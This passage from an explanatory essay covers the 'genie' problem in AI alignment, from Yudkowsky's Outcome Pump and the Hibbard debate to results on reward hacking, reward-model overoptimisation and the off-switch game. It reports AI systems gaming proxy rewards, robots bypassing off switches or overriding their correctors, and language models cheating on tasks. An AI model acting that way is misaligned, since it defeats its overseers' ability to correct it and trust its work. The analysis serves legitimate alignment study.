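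The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Its makers gave a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, so the pump should avoid anything upsetting enough to make the user press it. In the story, you reach for the button after the explosion, but a burning beam crushes you before you can press it.

The makers wanted to rule out outcomes you would regret, but they only ruled out outcomes in which you press the button. The button is what people now call a proxy objective, a measurable goal that designers give a system in place of what they want. It stays unpressed if you are happy, but also if you are dead. Replacing it with an approval button that you must press would not help much, since a falling beam could press it.

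Yudkowsky thought that such wishes sound safe because we never consider the plans we would find horrifying. If you asked a neighbour to get your mother out of a building, the neighbour might help or might pretend not to hear, but no one would think of blowing up the building. He found that some biologists had made the same mistake, considering only the solution they would have chosen themselves. V. C. Wynne-Edwards and others believed that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, animals would restrain their own breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

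### How much would a safe wish have to include?

You could keep adding patches, but each one records a single judgement that your brain would have made anyway. Yudkowsky compared this to programming a computer to do arithmetic by typing in sums one at a time. Stating the values behind the judgements would be better, but he went through a long list of those values to show why that is hard.

You want your mother alive and unburnt. You would rather she were rescued by a firefighter than by a giant purple monster that terrifies her, but the monster is better than letting her burn to death. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island is better than death but worse than having her home among her friends. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her. Yudkowsky then asked whether you would also sacrifice a convicted murderer, or two, or every copy and memory of a Bach fugue,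 and whether your answer would change if she had only eighteen months to live anyway.

He accepted that a complete description of these judgements must be finite, because a brain is finite. But he argued that even the shortest program that would produce human values is long. This is the complexity-of-value claim, from which he concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

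Yudkowsky's conclusion is probably too strong for the fire. A wish that your mother should soon be outside, alive, uninjured and calm, with nobody else hurt, fits in one sentence and would exclude nearly everything that goes wrong in the story. Yudkowsky would reply that you can't tell in advance which of your values a wish will put at risk, particularly if it covers many people or many years. A more powerful genie also has more ways to go wrong. It could get your mother further away with a nuclear weapon, by flinging her out of the Solar System, or by some method that would no more occur to us than a bomb would occur to a chimpanzee. His conclusion is therefore much more convincing for a superintelligence rearranging the world than for a machine with one small job.

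His three kinds of genie allow for this. One kind is not very powerful or intelligent. No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump. The third kind shares all your standards of judgement, so you can safely tell it, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for," though strictly you wouldn't need to tell it anything.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the post because people were citing the post as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He called that reading false and pointed out that the example contains no AI. The post is about how much information someone has to put into a machine's goals, not how much the machine knows. Some critics, though, think that a machine clever enough to know what we mean would solve much of the problem.

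### Watertight wishes and a table of disasters

Some people tried to write the perfect wish anyway, at least for fun. Yudkowsky opened his post with part of version 1.1 of a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project. The wisher asks for a healthy and "apparently normal" version of their current body that will heal at "a rate three sigmas faster than the average" and never be disabled by illness for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in any year.

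The wish is carefully drafted, but it's still easy to find holes in it. A spiteful genie could schedule two weeks of agony every year. The wish also requires the body to contain "my current mental state", which a literal-minded genie might ensure by never letting the wisher have another thought. Yudkowsky feared that the project was useless except to show how not to think about genies. He parodied it with a wish to get your mother out of a burning building, which rules out exploding the building, making its walls crumble so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until a rescue worker can remove her body.

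Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had joked about the subject in *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (2003), written for the SL4 list. The table is for a role-playing game in which the players try to build a Friendly AI. If they fail badly enough, they roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total to see what happens to the world. Seven of the 28 entries mention wishes. In one, people must apply for a wish by post, with three forms, a $25 fee and a 30-day wait. In another, the AI grants wishes only to those who believe in it, and never in a way that would convince a sceptic.

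The classic genie, which grants any spoken request literally, requires a total of 3, a one-in-a-thousand roll. The most likely totals are 16 and 17, each with a 7.5 per cent chance. On a 16, the AI explodes and hurts anyone within 30 metres, and on a 17, it announces that its invisible robots will fill the Earth in seven minutes, after which nothing seems to happen.

Several of the disasters would happen even if the wish were perfectly worded. In one, the AI carries out whatever a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves, "obeying the spirit as well as the letter". It understands its instructions perfectly, and the problem is who gives them. In another, everything works, but the AI suffered unbearably throughout its development and its makers never knew.

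The joke depends on readers already knowing the theme, so it is good evidence that SL4 members knew it. It is weaker evidence about anyone else, particularly because the list's most prominent writer on the subject wrote the table himself.

### The argument step by step

Without the stories, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People care about a great many things, and no short statement covers them all.
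2. Any wish short enough to write down therefore leaves some of them out.
3. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond the outcomes that its user has in mind, and ranks them only by how well they fit the wish.
4. Some of the outcomes that fit best are terrible in ways that the wish doesn't cover.
5. The wish is fixed in advance, so nobody can correct it on seeing what is about to happen.
6. So a powerful optimiser with a short wish will probably do something terrible.

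The claim that some of the best-fitting outcomes are terrible doesn't follow from the earlier claims. Leaving something out of a wish is harmless unless the optimiser can do better by sacrificing it. For example, the factory owner also didn't mention Bach's fugues, but nobody expects making bottles to destroy them. The danger arises when the wish and the things we left out of it compete for money, space or safety. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about when that happens.

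Yudkowsky emphasised the complexity of human values, but the argument relies at least as heavily on the wish being fixed. Even if our values are as complicated as he thought and the optimiser is as powerful, it might have to show us each plan and wait for our approval. If we can understand the plans, we can then reject the exploding building without having written a rule about explosions. We would still need our whole morality to judge the plans, but we wouldn't have to write it down. Wiener was more explicit about this condition, since his warning was about machines that we can't interfere with in time.

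Yudkowsky could answer that a machine will wait for approval only if its goals give it a reason to wait. Its makers would therefore have to get that part of its goals right in advance, and the regret button shows how easily they could get it wrong. This is a serious difficulty, but a smaller one than writing down an entire morality. Yudkowsky had himself proposed, in *Creating Friendly AI*, a machine that would treat its programmers' instructions as correctable evidence.

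In a commentary printed with Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen pointed out that engineers don't normally fix everything in advance. He wrote that engineering always involves "cycles of testing and refinement" and starts from existing designs. He complained that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how anyone got there. He argued that the route affects the risks, since a superhuman descendant of the self-driving car might go wrong in different ways from a descendant of the military robot.

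Testing would catch many bad wishes, but not necessarily the one in the table above, which works on a gentle setting and kills on a strong one. Testing therefore protects us better in a soft takeoff, when engineers could notice the first few failures while they were still small and change the wish.

### Smiling faces

Hibbard wanted regulators to make AI systems value human happiness, and in a 2001 paper he had suggested how a superintelligent machine might learn to do so. It would learn by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to earn rewards, and the reward would be people's happiness. Human trainers would teach the machine to recognise happiness from "human facial expressions, human voices and human body language", and its makers would then hard-wire that ability.

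In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used this proposal as a cautionary example. He suggested that such a machine might produce tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and their exchange of 15 June that year is the most detailed argument from the period about how a machine could learn the wrong wish. In the story of the burning building, the pump did exactly what its user specified, but here the trainers only give examples, from which the machine works out its own rule.

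Yudkowsky drew a comparison with a story in which the United States Army trained a neural network on photographs to detect camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the weather happened to differ between the photographs with tanks and those without. He later admitted in a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the story might be apocryphal, since he had found no first-hand report. Allen remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier and didn't find it enlightening. But the mistake it describes is a real hazard even if the story is untrue.

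Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario was absurd because it requires a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. He said these assumptions contradict each other, and that "Inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything." He also complained that Yudkowsky was blaming him for the failures of primitive neural networks. Reinforcement learning is a type of problem that many methods might solve, and Hibbard believed human brains were an example of a method that works.

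Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. A superintelligence could easily distinguish a smiley face from a smiling person, just as any computer can detect that two photographs contain different dots. But it couldn't learn from that difference which one counts as happiness. Similarly, nothing in a picture of a tank indicates that the picture is meant for detecting tanks. If the Army had wanted a weather detector, it might have used the same photographs and the same labels, and a machine that detected tanks would have been the wrong result.

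Yudkowsky illustrated this with two sets of data. In the first, the trainers label three human smiles as positive, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative. The machine then becomes superintelligent and meets 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanotechnology factories. The trainers want it to accept only the human smiles, but a rule that also accepts the smiley faces fits all fifteen training examples equally well. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide the 18 things into positive and negative, and the original labels are compatible with every one. He warned, "You cannot throw computing power at this problem"; something in the machine's design has to favour the right division.

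Hibbard's best answer was that people face the same difficulty and manage well. We constantly rely on other people to classify things as we do, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do. In a 2004 paper he had already replaced the hard-wired recognition with two layers of learning. The machine would learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement, and then learn how to behave from people's happiness.

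This was a bigger improvement than Yudkowsky acknowledged when he called the old and new proposals "not different in any important sense". A machine that keeps learning from people could ask about smiley faces when it first came across them. The wish would then no longer have to be fixed in advance, and it is the assumption that it must be fixed that makes the fifteen examples so inadequate.

Yudkowsky had a good objection to the new version, though. If expressions of agreement are the reward, the machine has to recognise those too, and it might build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of seeking people's agreement. Hibbard's appeal to consensus doesn't fully answer this. The machine may be able to tell that people don't regard a speaker as a person who agrees with them. Whether that affects its behaviour depends on whether its training has rewarded real agreement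 or only the sound of it, and the trainers can't settle that by making the machine more intelligent.

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his idea. In this version, the machine would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, so that it would concentrate on helping the miserable. It would combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gave it no reason simply to change the number of people. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people.

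Yudkowsky called this rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The list closely resembles the Open-Source Wish Project, in which each clause blocks a disaster its author happened to think of. The rule about death, for example, would give the machine a strong reason to keep people alive against their will, and it might treat them much as Williamson's machines did.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard claimed to have a working design. Yudkowsky said he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, apart perhaps from a piece of standard mathematics. Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He thought his later ideas were more likely to produce a friendly machine, and he called "more likely" "about as good as it gets" because he didn't believe anyone could prove that a machine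 would stay friendly for ever.

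## Can the genie worry be proved?

Nobody has proved that a powerful machine given a short wish will do something terrible, but since 2016 computer scientists have proved or measured several steps of the argument. Much of their work gives a precise form to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise it hard. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The results support the genie worry when the wish is fixed and the optimisation is strong, but they also suggest ways to avoid a bad outcome that are missing from the stories.

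### What happens to whatever the wish leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each. A robot's objective, which plays the part of the wish, includes only some of these features. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so those left out of the objective always compete with those in it. Each feature also has a minimum level.

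Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. This is because if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources on a feature that counts, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Suppose you have ten hours to divide between two activities, and spending x hours on the first and y hours on the second is worth √x + √y to you. The best split is five hours of each, which is worth 4.47. A robot that counts only x spends all ten hours on the first activity, which is worth 3.16.

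That's a loss, but hardly a catastrophe, and it could even be a gain. If the robot had found you spending an hour on each activity and wasting the other eight, you would have started with a value of 2, and the bad wish would have left you better off. If the value were x + y, you would lose nothing when the robot ignored y. But if the value is the sum of the natural logarithms of x and y, running out of either is intolerable. Five hours of each is then worth 3.2. The total drops to −2.3 if the robot leaves y a hundredth of an hour and to −11.5 if it leaves y a millionth, and it keeps falling without limit as y approaches zero.

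Their second theorem gives the general condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one feature left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. Every incomplete objective then eventually makes the person worse off without limit, whichever features it includes and whatever method the robot uses. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first part of the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being, but can reward only two of them. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

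The theorems confirm the bottle factory story, in which the owner's money and bottles compete for the same resources. They don't show that making bottles endangers Bach's fugues, because the model assumes that everything we care about competes with everything else. That assumption is strong for a factory but more reasonable for a superintelligence that could use all the matter and energy within reach.

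Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the objective while the robot works. At nine hours of x and one of y, a little more y is worth three times as much as a little more x, so the person should ask for y and reconsider when the two are equal. They proved that the person can keep gaining this way if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions, and doesn't obstruct the updates. If the robot also leaves unmentioned features alone, a suitable series of partial wishes leads to the best possible world. The person never has to write down everything they want, but they do have to recognise which features matter most at each point. The model therefore supports Wiener's warning about machines too fast to correct more than it supports Yudkowsky's claim that a safe wish must contain an entire morality.

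### How rarely a proxy is perfectly safe

A cautious designer might look for a proxy that could never mislead anyone. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues worked out what such a proxy would require. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for how an agent behaves) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

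Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another has a 90% chance each day of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen and otherwise cleans nothing. The first has the higher proxy score, 1 against 0.9, but its true reward averages 1 a day against 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of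 the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Restricting the choice to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

The definition of hackability is extremely strict, so this result does not prove that no short wish is safe. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders any pair of policies, even if no training process would ever compare them. A robot that fully optimises the two-room proxy still cleans the attic and the bedroom, and leaves only the kitchen dirty. Skalse and colleagues point out that an objective for washing dishes would undervalue a policy that solved climate change, which is no reason to think the objective dangerous. They say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

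They also claimed to prove that with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem. The original fails with only two policies, for example, because any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. In the corrected version, each policy is treated as a point recording how often it visits each situation, and the points must not all lie on one line.

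Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offered a more practical definition. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. So the robot that gave you ten hours of x was hacking if you had started with five hours of each, but not if you had been wasting eight hours a day. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses essentially the same definition and proves that its repaired rewards avoid hacking in this sense, a result the stricter definition would almost never allow.

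A wish can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and then takes a long time to get back. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent can reach it about once every hundred steps, for an average of about 10 a step. If a proxy reward mistakenly gives 50 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent scores best by staying there forever, even though the true reward for each step there is −1. The proxy values the goal correctly and overrates the means by only about a twentieth of the goal's value. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" makes a similar error when he wishes for money, which he wants only for what it could do for his family.

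### True reward rises, then falls

Theorems about complete optimisation don't show how much optimisation is too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this in language models. To train a chatbot, companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then optimise the chatbot for high scores from the reward model, which is a proxy for people's preferences.

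Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies were smaller models trained on most of those labels.

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two systems give to the same outputs. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is its square root, the gain in gold reward closely follows

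d(α − βd).

Here α describes how fast the reward rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the numbers look like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
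| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Someone who stopped at six answers would get most of the benefit and see no sign of trouble. By 24 million answers, taking the one with the best proxy score is no better than taking the first. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted only to known results.

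Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, d(α − β log d). The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the original model to achieve the same gain, so a distance that is dangerous for one method may be safe for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

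The rise and fall confirm that a wish can work well at low power and badly at high power. But the fall was gradual, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models made β smaller, so a better proxy could withstand more optimisation. They also expected a larger chatbot to exploit the proxy sooner, but one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. That's mild evidence against the idea that a more capable genie is automatically worse, though they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model on purpose.

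### Why the reward falls

Noise alone can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and the reward and error follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing high scorers then selects equally for merit and luck, so an answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy is expected to have a true reward only 2 above average. But the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score.

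The true reward falls only if its relationship to the reward model's score changes as the optimiser reaches unusual answers. If longer answers are usually better in the training examples, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those examples, and they get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues think this effect, which they call extremal Goodhart, caused most of the decline. The same effect occurs in the burning building, where distance from the centre is a good sign of safety among ordinary outcomes but a terrible one when the outcomes include an explosion.

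Fresh feedback should help, because a new reward model can be trained on the strange answers from the last round. For reinforcement learning, the formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds an extra gain of βd log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their experiment also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out the errors of real people, who sometimes approve of an answer that only appears to be what they want.

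Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how much difference the amount of feedback makes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons that people have made, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is how widely true rewards vary, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. With little data, allowing the model to move further from where it started brings no benefit, and K should grow only about as fast as log M.

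The gain grows very slowly with more data. If the amount of data is what limits the gain, doubling the gain requires roughly quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so someone who had used 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true preferences. The highest achievable reward grew almost exactly as the square root of log M. But for the smallest proxies, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models are useful largely because they generalise across answers. The formula also only limits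 the benefit of optimisation and does not predict harm.

### The Outcome Pump as a training method

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from the base model, the version they started with. Training then maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible result is

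π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) ÷ Z.

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model produces output x, r(x) is the score of that output, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the quantity that training maximises as λ log Z minus λ times the divergence between the trained model and π*. Training can't change the first part, and the second part lowers the total unless the trained model and π* are identical. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for agents, with x standing for everything an agent does from start to finish.

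Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump follows the same formula. An outcome's chance of escaping a reset corresponds to exp(r(x)/λ), and the base probabilities come from the laws of physics. In the invented figures for the fire, the score is the mother's distance from the centre of the building in metres. The gentle setting corresponds to a λ of about 8.7 and gives a 52 per cent chance of rescue. The strong setting halves that penalty to about 4.3 and gives a 99 per cent chance of a fatal explosion.

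The base probabilities, which statisticians call the prior, matter just as much. Keep the wish and the strong setting the same, and change only how likely an explosion was to begin with:

| Chance of an explosion without the pump | She stays inside | A firefighter carries her out | An explosion throws her out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| One in a billion | 8% | 84% | 8% |
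| One in a trillion | 8% | 92% | 0.01% |

The crude wish that killed her in the first row will probably save her in the other two. The pump story therefore depends on the easily missed assumption that the horrifying outcome is likely enough at the start for the wish to produce it.

A language model's prior comes mostly from what people write, and people asked to rescue someone's mother very rarely suggest blowing up the building. In this respect, a lightly optimised language model is more like the neighbour in Yudkowsky's essay than like the pump.

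There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, the prior covers what the model writes, not what happens when somebody carries it out, so an ordinary-looking plan can still have unforeseen results. Second, a weak enough penalty lets the score overwhelm any prior that doesn't completely rule out the bad outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalty as controlling how far training updates the original model, so that a strong penalty produces only a modest change.

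The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, which it rarely does. When Gao and colleagues tried different penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked no better than stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on the details of their setup.

### When a small change is enough

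A penalty for diverging from the base model works only if a large change in score requires a large change in behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this condition can fail. Whether it does depends on the tails of the proxy's error, meaning how quickly huge errors become rare. This happens extremely fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and much more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

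Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t is 1 in t², which is a heavy tail. One answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million. A policy that behaves like the base model 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives one of those answers has an average proxy score of more than 1,000. Yet its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02, a tenth of what it takes to pick the better of two answers. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the policy is no more useful than the base model. No penalty on KL divergence can prevent this, because a policy that uses still rarer errors, and uses them less often, can keep raising its score while the divergence shrinks towards zero. For example, one answer in a million trillion is overrated by more than a billion. Giving such an answer once in 100,000 times brings the average score above 10,000, with a divergence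 of only about 0.0003.

If errors follow a bell curve, the same trick barely raises the average score. An error that occurs once in a trillion is only about seven standard deviations above average, so giving such an answer once in 1,000 times raises the average score by about 0.007 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy as useful as you like.

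The real reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which is reassuring about those models. But they expected that future sources of reward might have heavy tails, because these are common in the real world. The theorem also doesn't account for how rarely training by trial and error would come across a one-in-a-trillion answer. A model trained this way would almost never see such an answer, so it couldn't learn to repeat it. A system that deliberately searched for flaws in its reward might find one. The heavy-tailed case is therefore closer to the original fear of a clever genie than to the chatbots of 2022.

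### How much information does a safe wish need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) came closest to proving the genie argument as a whole. Their agent knows its environment well and chooses whatever policy scores highest on a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes. They compare it with an agent whose policy depends on neither the environment nor the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximised an equally random objective would rearrange the world into something we probably couldn't live in. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes.

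Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. For example, suppose a tolerable world needs a million independent yes-or-no details to be right, and a superintelligence can set all of them. If a wish specifies 999,000 details, the remaining thousand are set by an objective unrelated to our preferences. The chance that they all come out right is 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000. An agent able to change only ten details could get at most ten wrong.

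This supports Yudkowsky's claim about the length of a safe wish and shows where it applies. Marklund and colleagues proved that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make it useful as well as safe, so the danger comes from combining great ability with a fixed objective about outcomes. Their result does not cover objectives about the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do. They acknowledge that such objectives have a drawback, since much of the hope for superintelligence is that it will find methods nobody knows how to demonstrate.

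They say their results apply to any objective that the AI industry now produces. Whether they do depends on how much information is too much for developers to supply. A million details is a lot for someone writing a wish by hand, but developers can supply huge numbers of human judgements and trillions of words of text. If our preferences follow patterns that a machine can learn, the details aren't independent, and specifying them could take far less information than their number suggests.

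### The regret button, reconsidered

The Outcome Pump's regret button failed because the pump only avoided futures in which somebody pressed it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot for which a press of its off switch is useful information. The robot's goal is to maximise what a particular person values, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

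Suppose the robot believes there is a 0.6 probability that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −12. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and disabling the switch would lower it by 4.8.

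Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for the person to decide is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Such a robot would have no reason to drop a burning beam on its owner, because doing so would deprive it of the owner's advice. The machines in Omohundro's argument, by contrast, resist shutdown because it would stop them pursuing a goal they are sure about. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had relied on a similar uncertainty to that of Hadfield-Menell's robot.

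The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10.8e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 44 per cent. But a robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is worth +10 expects 9.78 from acting at once, and should wait only if the person errs less than about 1.2 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting, even if the person never errs, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

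Sometimes we would want a robot to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot whose designers had given it a false belief, with no room for doubt, would treat its owner the same way. It would calculate correctly from that belief and override the people trying to correct it.

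Designers can't solve this just by making the robot very unsure of what the person wants. It would then ask permission for everything and often propose the wrong action, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The proof also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only by watching them. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

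The game also doesn't explain how to give a machine the goal of maximising what somebody values. It starts with a robot that already has its user's goals and lacks only some of the facts, which is close to the genie that Yudkowsky said you could safely ask to do what you should wish for. A designer who tried to define "what the person values" by a measurable signal, such as whether the person presses the switch, would face the same problem as with the regret button.

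## Does a machine that understands us escape the genie worry?

A machine that knows what we mean doesn't have to rely on our exact words, which removes one way for a wish to go wrong. But it might still not do what we mean, and people have argued since 2007 about whether understanding is enough. For most of that time, no machine understood ordinary requests well enough to test this. Language models now do. They usually carry out requests as intended, but some have cheated on tasks even though they could say that the user wouldn't approve.

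### Asking the genie first

In the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, readers looked for a wish that would avoid the problem. One proposed "I wish for you to interpret my wishes how I interpret them" and asked whether anyone could find a problem with it, and others found several. A person's interpretation of a wish may depend on how well they slept or on the order in which they are questioned, and much of it may not exist until somebody asks. So the genie would need a model of the wisher good enough to answer questions the wisher had never considered.

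Another commenter replied that the cases that are hard to predict are mostly ones we don't mind about. Suppose the genie has to choose between a 200-year life with a 20 per cent chance of a painful death and a 201-year life with a 21 per cent chance. If it chose wrongly, the wisher would be only slightly displeased. Turning the wisher into a fungal colony would be far worse, and any genie that knew anything about people would know that. This is a good reply for most wishes, but it works less well when people care a great deal and still don't know what they want. Yudkowsky asks in his post, for example, whether to rescue only your mother's head if a team is waiting outside to freeze it.

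By 2013 the objection had become sharper. A commenter wrote that a superintelligence asked to make paperclips must know that you don't want it to kill anyone. The commenter argued that if it knows what you mean, you can program it to make paperclips that way. You can also question it about its plan and make the wish only if you like the answer. On this view, the burning building story is misleading because its genie understands nothing.

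Questioning the machine is the more practical suggestion, but how well it works depends on how many plans the machine considers. Suppose one plan in a hundred is disastrous, and you miss one in a thousand of the disastrous ones. If the machine shows you the first plan it thinks of, you will approve a disaster about once in 100,000 times. Now suppose it searches a million plans for the one that best fits your stated goal among those you would approve. Ten thousand of them are disastrous, and you would miss the flaw in ten. If one of those ten fits the goal better than every harmless plan, the machine will show you that one, without any deception or intent to harm you.

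### Told and meant

*Using computers to find a cure*, a LessWrong post from 2013, approached the genie worry from a programmer's point of view. If you type "cure cancer" into an optimisation algorithm, you get an error message. You would first need to build a crude model of human cells and define a score, such as the fraction of cancer cells a drug disrupts multiplied by the fraction of healthy cells it leaves working. A drug that disrupts 90 per cent of the cancer cells and spares 90 per cent of the healthy ones scores 0.81. A poison that kills every cell scores 1 × 0 = 0, so maximising the score would not lead the algorithm to cure cancer by killing the patient.

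An AI that took spoken requests would be a different program. It would have to work out what the speaker was thinking to understand the request, then turn that into a goal. The post argues that a genie that does what we say but not what we mean seems easier to build only because it would be a worse product. Real software doesn't divide neatly into what we told it and what we meant.

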